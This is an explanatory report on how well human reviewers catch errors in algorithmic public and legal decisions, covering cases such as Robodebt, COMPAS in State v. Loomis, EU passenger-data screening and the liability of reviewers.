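Simon Vinge, the union's chief economist, had asked for a meaningful explanation that someone without programming skills could follow. After waiting almost a year, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, who supervise Swedish authorities, and then received a screenshot of the decision tree. A claimant whose renewal fails needs to know which condition the software treated as unmet. Thousands of lines of code or a picture of the whole tree don't show this directly, though an expert can use the code to check whether the rules are lawful for everyone.

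British researchers can't count on getting either. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) reports that in a tribunal case that year about a DWP system, there was a strong public interest in disclosure, but the system did not make fully automated decisions.

Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, view Trelleborg's automated system more favourably than its critics do. They found that automation had mainly positive effects on how civil servants used their discretion and supported their professional values. Claimants could expect a decision within days. But the researchers interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers, not claimants, so their study is better evidence of how these groups experienced the system than of whether its refusals were right.

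### A tool that only highlights

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses software much more modestly. Its tool SAMU, introduced in 2021, helps caseworkers read the medical certificates of people who claim long-term sickness benefits. The caseworker sees the full certificate in one view and SAMU's analysis in another, which picks out sentences that appear to describe an impairment or a limit on what the person can do. SAMU makes no recommendation, so the decision is a human one under almost any legal test.

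Enqvist (2024) argues in *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar* (Black boxes and blind spots) that the tool may still influence the result. Caseworkers usually have no medical training, and the certificate is often the only evidence. Highlighting marks some parts of the certificate as important and, by implication, the rest as unimportant.

SAMU looks for categories in an international classification of functioning and disability. It has 7 models for impairments of mental function, where the agency counts about 20 categories, and 14 models for limits on activity, where the agency counts about 80. The missing categories may be the rarer ones, so SAMU may miss less than four-fifths of what matters. But when a certificate describes a problem that no model covers, the caseworker has to find it without help, on a screen that gives the impression that the relevant passages have already been found.

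Doctors' varied wording causes further gaps. The developers found about 9,200 ways of describing problems with emotional functions in the certificates they used for training. The models are therefore more likely to miss a problem when a doctor describes it in an unusual way. The agency can make SAMU more sensitive, but SAMU will then highlight more irrelevant sentences, and caseworkers may stop paying attention to the highlights.

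Enqvist's most distinctively legal concern is that SAMU reinforces the agency's practice of assessing claims as a chain from diagnosis to impairment to limited activity. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2022 that a claimant does not need a complete chain to qualify for sickness benefit, and the ruling also matters for the benefits SAMU handles. The law requires an overall assessment of the person's ability to work. If the sentences SAMU highlights don't contain a complete chain, a caseworker might refuse a claim that the law would allow.

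Enqvist's article does not measure how often this happens, and the tool may help more people than it harms by highlighting sentences that a tired caseworker would have missed. The agency could find out by giving some caseworkers highlighted certificates and others plain ones, and comparing their decisions.

The AI Act may apply only lightly to SAMU. From December 2027 the Act's duties will cover software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, but it generally exempts tools that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. The agency could argue that SAMU's highlighting only prepares material. A critic could reply that software that scans a patient's certificate for signs of reduced function evaluates the patient's health and therefore profiles the patient.

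### Robodebt

The Australian government automated a check on unemployment benefits that had depended on staff. The benefit varied with what a claimant earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual totals. When tax and benefit records appeared to disagree, benefits staff used to investigate and could ask an employer for payslips. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, tested in 2015 and expanded in 2016, software sent the claimant a notice instead. If the claimant didn't supply the missing details, the software could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt.

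Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job, earned nothing for the second half and correctly reported this to the benefits agency. The software would average the A$26,000 total over all 26 fortnights, and so attribute A$1,000 of income to each of the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing.

The consequences depend on the benefit rules. Under simplified, invented rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100:

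| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software would issue demands totalling A$5,850 to someone who owed nothing, even though the annual total and the arithmetic were correct. Averaging is accurate only for someone with steady earnings all year, which people who claim unemployment benefit for part of the year rarely have.

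A caseworker who looked at the dates of employment could have seen the mistake. Automation removed that opportunity and let the government pursue far more people. Reported volumes rose from about 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week. Claimants also had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier. Some had lost their payslips, and others paid because they assumed the government was right.

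In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that the debt demand had no valid basis, because averaged income could not show that she had been overpaid in any particular fortnight. The legal defect, as in Tameside, was that the authority lacked the information it needed to reach its conclusion. The demand would have been just as unlawful if an official had calculated the average by hand and signed the letter.

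The tribunal that heard benefit appeals had identified the problem long before. In 2017 Terry Carney, one of its members, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in court, but it did not stop the scheme either. The decisions were not public, so other claimants could not rely on them. People who appealed got individual remedies, but the software kept producing the same error.

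By the time the scheme ended, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to a 2021 Federal Court judgment. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, on top of A$112 million in an earlier settlement. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate or support with software. Claimants might have learned from such a notice that a computer had calculated their debt, but not that the method was wrong.

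### Passenger data at the border

European border police work with software that produces many false alarms. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data, such as names, itineraries and payment details, to a special unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly, in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19).

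A human must review every match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The Court explained this requirement with figures from 2018 and 2019, when reviewers found that the software had wrongly identified at least five out of every six people it flagged. The European Commission's figures for 2019 are similar. For every 100,000 passengers, the software flagged 590, and reviewers cleared about 480 of them.

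These figures show that review at this stage was more than a formality, at least on average. Reviewers who confirmed whatever the software produced would have sent all 590 people's details to the police. But the remaining 110 were not necessarily criminals, since the unit only judged that they needed a closer look. The figures also don't show how many dangerous passengers the software missed, because nobody reviewed the other 99,410.

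The Court also specified how to carry out the review. National law must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for judging whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime. The reviewers must check that the match is not discriminatory and keep a record of their work. If they find no reasonable suspicion, they may not pass the match on. If the software and the reviewer disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

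This is far more detailed than a demand for "meaningful" involvement, and its rules constrain the reviewer as well as the software. A reviewer with complete freedom might clear business travellers and forward everyone with a foreign-sounding name. Written criteria make that less likely and let someone else check the reviewer's decisions afterwards.

The Court also required that people set the software's criteria in advance, and that the criteria take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt. It ruled out machine-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weight without human intervention. It reasoned that nobody might be able to say why such a system had flagged a passenger, so neither the reviewer nor a court could check the reason. A model that learns from past data but stays fixed until people approve a new version might be permissible, though if it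 were opaque, its flags would still be hard to review or challenge.

The EU has built a similar division of labour into ETIAS, a travel authorisation scheduled to start in late 2026 for visitors who don't need a visa. The system approves an application automatically if its checks find no match. If they find one, a national official has to consider the application and may not refuse it automatically for fitting a risk profile.

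The US Department of Homeland Security draws a different conclusion from human review, arguing that its AI tools are not high-risk because a person reviews their output. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), by a researcher at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this argument a fallacy because the output influences the reviewer. The European figures support part of this criticism, because if five out of six matches are wrong, the need for human review is a sign of how risky the software is.

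### A secret score in the courtroom

Judges also use algorithmic advice. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors had linked the car to a drive-by shooting, but Loomis denied taking part in it. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from an interview and the person's criminal record. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

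Loomis appealed, arguing that the score violated due process. He could not test its accuracy because the company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret. The score also took gender into account, and it described how people with similar characteristics had behaved, whereas a defendant has the right to be sentenced as an individual.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments. It held that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the program, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate. A judge may consider the score as long as it isn't the deciding factor. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that justify the sentence on their own. The score may help the judge decide whether an offender can safely remain in the community, or under what conditions.

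That distinction is hard to apply. A judge who concludes from a score that an offender can't safely remain in the community has come very close to choosing prison because of the score.

The court also required the report to carry five written warnings:

- the company's trade secrets prevent anyone from seeing how the program weighs its factors
- the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual
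- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
- some studies suggest that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- its designers meant it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing

A 2017 commentary in the *Harvard Law Review* doubted that these warnings would make judges much more sceptical. The warnings tell a judge that the score may be wrong but not by how much. If a defendant scores 8 out of 10, a judge who has read all five warnings still can't tell whether to treat the score as a 7 or a 4, or to ignore it. The commentary added that warnings do nothing to reduce the pressure on judges to use such tools.

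The warnings may help the defence, because a lawyer can point to them when asking the judge to set the score aside. But the safeguard depends on the judge knowing how much the score affected the decision. The judge in Loomis's case later stated that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody, including the judge, can verify such a statement, because the judge had seen the score before deciding.

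Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The court had declined the company's offer to file a brief in the case. Under the English Tameside duty, at least as Huq reads it, a court would ask what an authority had found out about a tool before relying on it. Loomis, by contrast, lets a judge rely on a tool that neither the judge nor the defendant can examine, provided that someone has warned the judge about it.

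The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit an offence. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so a European version of COMPAS that helped officials assess a convicted offender would probably be legal. But it would probably count as high-risk, so from December 2027 its users would have to be able to interpret its output, which would be hard if its formula were secret.

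## Do human reviewers catch the algorithm's errors?

A reviewer who can change the software's decisions can correct its mistakes, but can also turn a right decision into a wrong one. Let *e* be the share of cases the software gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. The errors left after review are the ones reviewers missed plus the ones they added:

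final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a benefits office uses software that decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 of them wrong. Its reviewers correct 200 of the errors (40 percent) but also reverse 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions (3 percent). The office ends up with 585 wrong decisions, so review raises the error rate from 5 to 5.85 percent, even though the reviewers are about 13 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one.

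Review lowers the error rate only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently, if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When the software errs in 5 percent of cases, *h* must be more than 19 times *f*. The table shows how the same reviewers would affect the error rate with better and worse software.

| Software's error rate | Error rate after review | Ratio of *h* to *f* needed to break even |
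|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.57% | 99 |
| 5% | 5.85% | 19 |
| 7% | 6.99% | about 13 |
| 20% | 14.4% | 4 |

Reviewers who improve the results of poor software can therefore worsen those of good software. At the EU's passenger data units, at least five out of six flags were wrong, so reviewers were almost certain to improve the results for the people flagged. A reviewer who confirms everything, like Wagner's rubber stamp, has an *h* and an *f* of zero and doesn't change the error rate.

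The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If the 200 corrected errors were refusals that would have left people without food, and the 285 new ones were small overpayments, the office might reasonably prefer the higher error rate. The office could not detect the damage from the override rate, which would show only that reviewers changed 4.85 percent of all decisions and not that most of those changes were wrong.

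### Students and the worst advice

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran the 2024 experiment on human oversight that Oxford Law Blogs described. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. They knew the two sources were equally accurate on average. One group of 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged, and the other 184 could adjust it.

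Participants who could not adjust the model's estimate chose the model 66 percent of the time. Letting participants adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points but also made the predictions slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points.

These participants intervened often, changing 63 percent of the estimates. But they adjusted the worst estimates, which were at least 26 points off, less often than the better ones (60 percent versus 64 percent), and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

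One likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts as the model. When a student with an average profile had a very high score, participants could not tell from those facts that the model's estimate was wrong. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant is better placed to catch an error, because they can learn facts the model doesn't have.

### Better than whom?

Many experiments compare people who use AI with people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, build on their 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled 370 results, mostly from older, non-generative AI. In that meta-analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that gap would be 2.3 points.

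The new analysis covers generative AI and pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

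An office can use the first comparison to judge whether software would help its staff. But an organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer to its software needs to know how well the software does alone. In decision tasks, the AI alone clearly outperformed people alone, which suggests that people often made its results worse.

Results varied widely around these averages. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, but they caution that this doesn't prove the division caused the improvement. Their performance measures also include speed and creative quality, which matter less to someone whose benefit claim a reviewer has wrongly refused.

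*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People working alone answered 55.5 percent of its questions correctly, and working with OpenAI's GPT-4o raised their performance by 24 percentage points on average. The combination also did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes on many tasks, so people have fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. Solving a problem with an AI is also different from checking its finished decision.

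### Forty-one policies and their shared assumption

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this.

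Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release. Studies also cast doubt on the usual remedies. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation even when it is wrong, and in one experiment people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes.

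Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The two findings are compatible. If the algorithm's advice is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it will improve the average result but make them less likely to catch the occasional error.

Some of Green's evidence is positive. Staff who screened child abuse reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green also accepts that better design could improve oversight, but still wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it.

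### Judges, lenders and welfare offices

Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on criminal risk scores, including the first randomised field trial. The trial, with a sample of 1,891, tested the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool used to recommend either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time when it was available, but having it did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions.

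*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the trial, found that the tool's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions where the two disagreed. The tool would also have misjudged more defendants on its own than the judge did unaided. Showing the judge the recommendations helped the court little, but letting the tool decide would have led to worse decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

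In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a larger group of bail judges, 62 according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address predicted little about a defendant's conduct.

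Researchers can't count such mistakes directly, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show that they would have returned to court. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened if those defendants had been released. Lenders have the same problem. They can count the bad loans that their reviewers approved, but they can't tell how many of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

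*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) uses documents, roundtables and expert interviews to map how people and software make consumer credit decisions in Germany. These methods can reveal what influences reviewers, but not how many errors they catch. The study also shows that what counts as an error depends on whom you ask. For a lender, a good decision must at least be profitable, be lawful and carry a low risk of default. An applicant who missed payments during an illness and has since recovered may consider a refusal a mistake even if it meets all those conditions.

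Züger and colleagues propose adding the handling of special cases to the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identified. This differs from checking routine results. A loan officer may add little by rechecking an ordinary score but can contribute by taking over an application that the software was not built to assess.

In *How Context Matters* (July 2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska observes that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on software. The article offers a framework for also studying how context affects oversight by welfare caseworkers. If two welfare offices use the same tool but only one gives its caseworkers time to question the results, better training in the other office may not make up for the lack of time.

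The people affected by a decision can't see whether its reviewer catches the algorithm's errors. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then showed 223 participants scenarios in which a city looked for illegal rentals. Participants rated the decision-maker as more capable and benevolent when a person worked with the software than when the software decided alone. Those who saw the decision-maker as more capable and honest also tended to see the process as fairer.

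Earlier studies found little or no such difference, so the effect may depend on the setting. The effect is also on how fair people think a described process is, not on how accurate it is. A city could make its decisions look fairer by adding a reviewer who corrects nothing, and complaints might fall even while errors increased.

### Automation bias and the control problem

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The best known is automation bias, which misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI, and wrong advice distorted their judgments, particularly if they saw it before forming their own.

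Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this difficulty since around 1980, mainly in aircraft and industrial plants. Some call it the control problem. The more reliable a system becomes, the harder it is for its supervisor to stay alert and ready to step in, because someone who has seen it succeed hundreds of times reasonably stops checking. The danger is greatest with systems that are very good but not perfect, since people stay watchful when a system fails often and are hardly needed when it practically never fails.

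In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Organisations automate a task because machines do it better than people, then ask people to check the machines. A person can't follow all the calculations as they happen, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Even motivated people struggle to keep watching a screen for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. They also lose skills they no longer practise, so a caseworker who has confirmed recommendations for five years may be worse at deciding a claim than they were when the software arrived.

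The control problem makes review even less likely to reduce errors. The table above kept *h* at 40 percent for all software, but if reviewers relax as the software improves, *h* falls along with *e*. Suppose the software errs in 1 percent of cases, and reviewers catch 20 percent of the errors but reverse 1 percent of the correct results. Review would then raise the error rate from 1 to 1.79 percent.

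*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the Act's provision on awareness of automation bias. That provision is unlikely to be enough, because, according to Green, the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Having people make a provisional decision before they see the recommendation looks more promising.

Automation bias isn't universal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in one study the influence of the recommendations declined over time. Instead, the judges seem to err by overriding the wrong recommendations.

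### Selective distrust

Some reviewers accept advice that suits them and reject advice that doesn't. In sentencing research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges who departed from an algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Such discretion adds a bias the software may not have had.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. About a third got no advice from software. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both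 and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the fair one. Without software, participants had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led them to favour men and to discriminate against Italian applicants.

Participants did not follow either model closely. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as distrust of algorithms, and say participants overrode the fair model partly to favour the people they preferred. But personal preferences affected the choices about as much without software as with it. So the reviewers' decisions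 still reflected their own bias as well as some of the generic model's.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Recruiters who believe that managers like a biased tool's results may therefore not challenge it, even if the company relies on them to do so. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

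### Too little time and information

A reviewer under time pressure may miss an error even if they don't trust the software. A caseworker has to open the payslips to find that a claimant's income figure is wrong, but can agree with the recommendation in one click. Time pressure therefore reduces *h* most when reviewers have to search the file to find errors. Research on complacency also finds that people monitor a machine less well when they have other tasks to attend to, as they do in most offices.

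More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the relevant facts. If the software and the reviewer see the same incorrect income figure, both will probably get the claim wrong. Reviewers also need to learn how their past decisions turned out. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they got no such feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 370 results from Vaccaro and colleagues' first study and found that combining feedback on outcomes with explanations from the AI was a promising way to improve joint performance.

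Feedback is hard to provide when one kind of mistake goes undetected. A caseworker who pays a fraudulent claim may hear about it months later, but one who refuses an honest claim will hear nothing unless the claimant appeals, and could come to believe that being strict always works.

### Fear of blame

A reviewer may know that the software is wrong and still go along with it. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, a judge who overrode a recommendation to detain has to explain the override, while a judge who followed a recommendation to release can cite the tool's recommendation.

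Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright argues that this fits an explanation based on incentives, since judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. On this account, the recommendations gave judges cover for decisions they might have preferred anyway, and did not necessarily persuade them.

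Public scrutiny can lead judges to override the algorithm less often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial barely changed, so the extra caution seems to have brought little benefit.

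Fear of blame and automation bias both lead reviewers to agree with the software, so they look the same in the records, but they need different remedies. Hiding the score until the reviewer has formed a view might reduce automation bias, but it would do little for a reviewer who then changes a sound decision to match the score and avoid blame.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Sele and Chugunova's participants had never assessed students for a living, and they could lose only a small bonus by being wrong. An experienced admissions officer might notice signs that they missed, but might also dismiss good advice. An experiment with students can't show whether experts would do better overall. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited on online work platforms generally benefited less from AI than other participants, so the choice of participants does affect the findings.

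Laboratory tasks also give participants a short, tidy set of facts, whereas a judge hears lawyers argue, reads police reports and sees the defendant. Some of this extra information is valuable and some is distracting. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that leaving it out can make human predictions look better than they would be in court. Leaving it out also removes the chance to discover something the software doesn't know.

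Institutions are even harder to reproduce in an experiment. A participant who spends half an hour on the task has no caseload, no manager who dislikes overrides and no colleague to ask. The participant also doesn't use the same tool for a year, see it succeed and gradually stop checking it. The Commission's experiment is more relevant than most because it used real professionals, but they chose between fictional job and loan applications for a payment of around five euros.

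Field studies do include all these pressures, but they can seldom establish which decisions were wrong or what the software would have done alone. The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills is especially useful because it measured harm using hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the algorithm produced.

### Where review helps

American child protection agencies receive far more reports of suspected abuse than they can investigate. In the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, teams of about five social workers discussed each report and chose which families to visit, usually within minutes. For a randomly selected set of families, the teams could also consult an algorithm that scored the child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20, but they could ignore the score. The trial had a sample of 4,681.

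Injury-related hospital admissions were 21 percent lower among children whose cases the teams could assess with the algorithm. With it, the teams visited more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in good health, without carrying out more investigations overall or simply picking the highest scores.

The score summarised the family's past records, while the social workers also knew what the caller had just reported. The researchers' analysis of the teams' notes suggests that with the algorithm, the workers no longer had to search for old records and could concentrate on what had changed in the family. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The workers were short of time, and the software saved them work rather than giving them another result to check.

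Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone, because letting it decide without workers was neither legal nor practical. They conclude that workers with the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The trial took place in one county, and group discussion may have contributed to its success. An agency that showed the same score to a single employee with a long queue might get a different result.

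The choice of cases to review also matters. Suppose the benefits office's software gets 2 percent of 9,000 straightforward claims wrong and 32 percent of 1,000 difficult ones. That makes 180 errors in the straightforward claims and 320 in the difficult ones, the same total of 500 as before. The reviewers still fix 40 percent of errors and wrongly change 3 percent of correct decisions.

| Claims reviewed | Wrong decisions after review | Error rate |
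|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5% |
| All 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Only the 1,000 difficult claims | about 392 | about 3.9% |

The office would make fewer mistakes if it didn't review the straightforward claims, and its reviewers would have ten times as long for each difficult one. But this works only if the office can tell which claims are difficult. The 180 people whose straightforward claims were wrongly decided would get no review unless they complained.

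## Who answers for a hybrid decision that goes wrong?

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring program confuses an applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name, and a clerk confirms the refusal without opening the file. The clerk made the final decision, the bank chose the software and set the clerk's workload, and the software company built a program that mixes people up. Each of them can blame another. Whom the applicant can hold responsible depends on the area of law:

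| Law | The reviewer | The organisation using the software | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Normally not liable for work done on the employer's behalf | Fines, and compensation unless it proves it was in no way responsible | Liable for breaching its own duties or its customer's instructions |
| US federal employment discrimination law | Supervisors are generally not personally liable | Liable as the employer | Possibly liable as the employer's agent |
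| Britain's Equality Act | Can be liable alongside the employer | Liable for its employees' acts at work | Can be liable if it acts as the employer's agent |
| EU product liability law | Not liable | Normally not liable unless it substantially modifies the software | Liable for defects that cause injury, damage property or destroy data |
| English public law | The court reviews the authority's decision, not the official's conduct | A court can cancel a public body's decision, but damages are rare | Normally answers only to the authority, under their contract |

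The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They explicitly treat software as a product and don't require victims to prove carelessness, but they don't cover a refused loan. The AI Act imposes duties on providers and deployers but doesn't give victims a right to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. The loan applicant would therefore probably claim against the bank under the GDPR.

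None of this stops a bank that has to pay compensation from disciplining or dismissing the clerk who confirmed the refusal. The bank may find that easier than admitting that its staff had no time to read the files.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, these workers can absorb the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator is easy to blame because they were closest to the accident, whereas several teams may have made the important design choices years earlier.

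One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then had to deal with a confusing emergency. They made serious mistakes, but automation had helped create the conditions for those mistakes.

A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the crash from the official investigation. Uber expected the employee at the wheel to keep both hands hovering above it, ready to take over. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software had no category for a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk, so it spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying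 her, for example as a vehicle and a bicycle. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the collision.

The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Chiodo and colleagues say the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. This is a slight overstatement, because Uber settled with members of the victim's family.

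Elish's argument holds even if the operator was at fault. An attentive driver might have braked in time, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a road for long periods with nothing to do, and people are known to be bad at that.

### Liable but not in control

Wagner found a similar mismatch between liability and control in self-driving cars, border searches and Facebook's content moderation. In a self-driving car, the driver is there partly to assure the public that someone will be liable for an accident. Yet the studies Wagner cites found that drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 for adequate control, by which time most emergencies are over.

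According to Wagner, a police officer who searches a traveller at the border on the software's suggestion is personally liable for the search, while no legal framework makes the developers liable for the software's errors. The claim about officers is too general, since in many countries the police force or the state pays for an officer's mistakes. But the officer may still face a complaint or disciplinary action for acting on a lead that was hard to ignore.

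Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each post. Some worked in the Philippines for a few dollars an hour and handled thousands of cases a day. Software chose which posts they saw, partly by counting complaints, and other software checked their answers. Wagner suggests that Facebook employed them partly to give the impression that people were in charge. That is hard to prove, and Wagner accepts that the moderators also did work Facebook could not yet automate.

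Wagner proposes seven criteria for telling whether a person has real agency:

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation |
|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for each decision |
| Qualifications | The person lacks the skills for the task |
| Liability | The person bears heavy liability if the system fails |
| Support | The person gets little help with demanding or distressing work |
| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system instead of the system serving the person |
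| Information | The person can't see everything relevant |
| Authority | The person can't change the result, or hardly ever does |

Wagner uses liability as a criterion because an organisation may have included the person mainly to take the blame. The threat of liability could also make people more careful, however. Liability is weak evidence by itself, since a surgeon bears heavy liability and has a great deal of control, but it is stronger evidence when the person also lacks time and information.

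Wagner also criticises what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault. Under that assumption, a company can escape scrutiny of its software by putting a person next to it. He wants the person's role to meet minimum standards before the company gets any legal benefit from it, and thinks people with little agency should not bear much liability.

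An EU regulation on reporting aviation safety incidents calls for a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience but don't tolerate gross negligence. A benefits office could treat its caseworkers the same way. A caseworker who missed an error after following the office's procedure would keep their job, and the office would have to examine the procedure.

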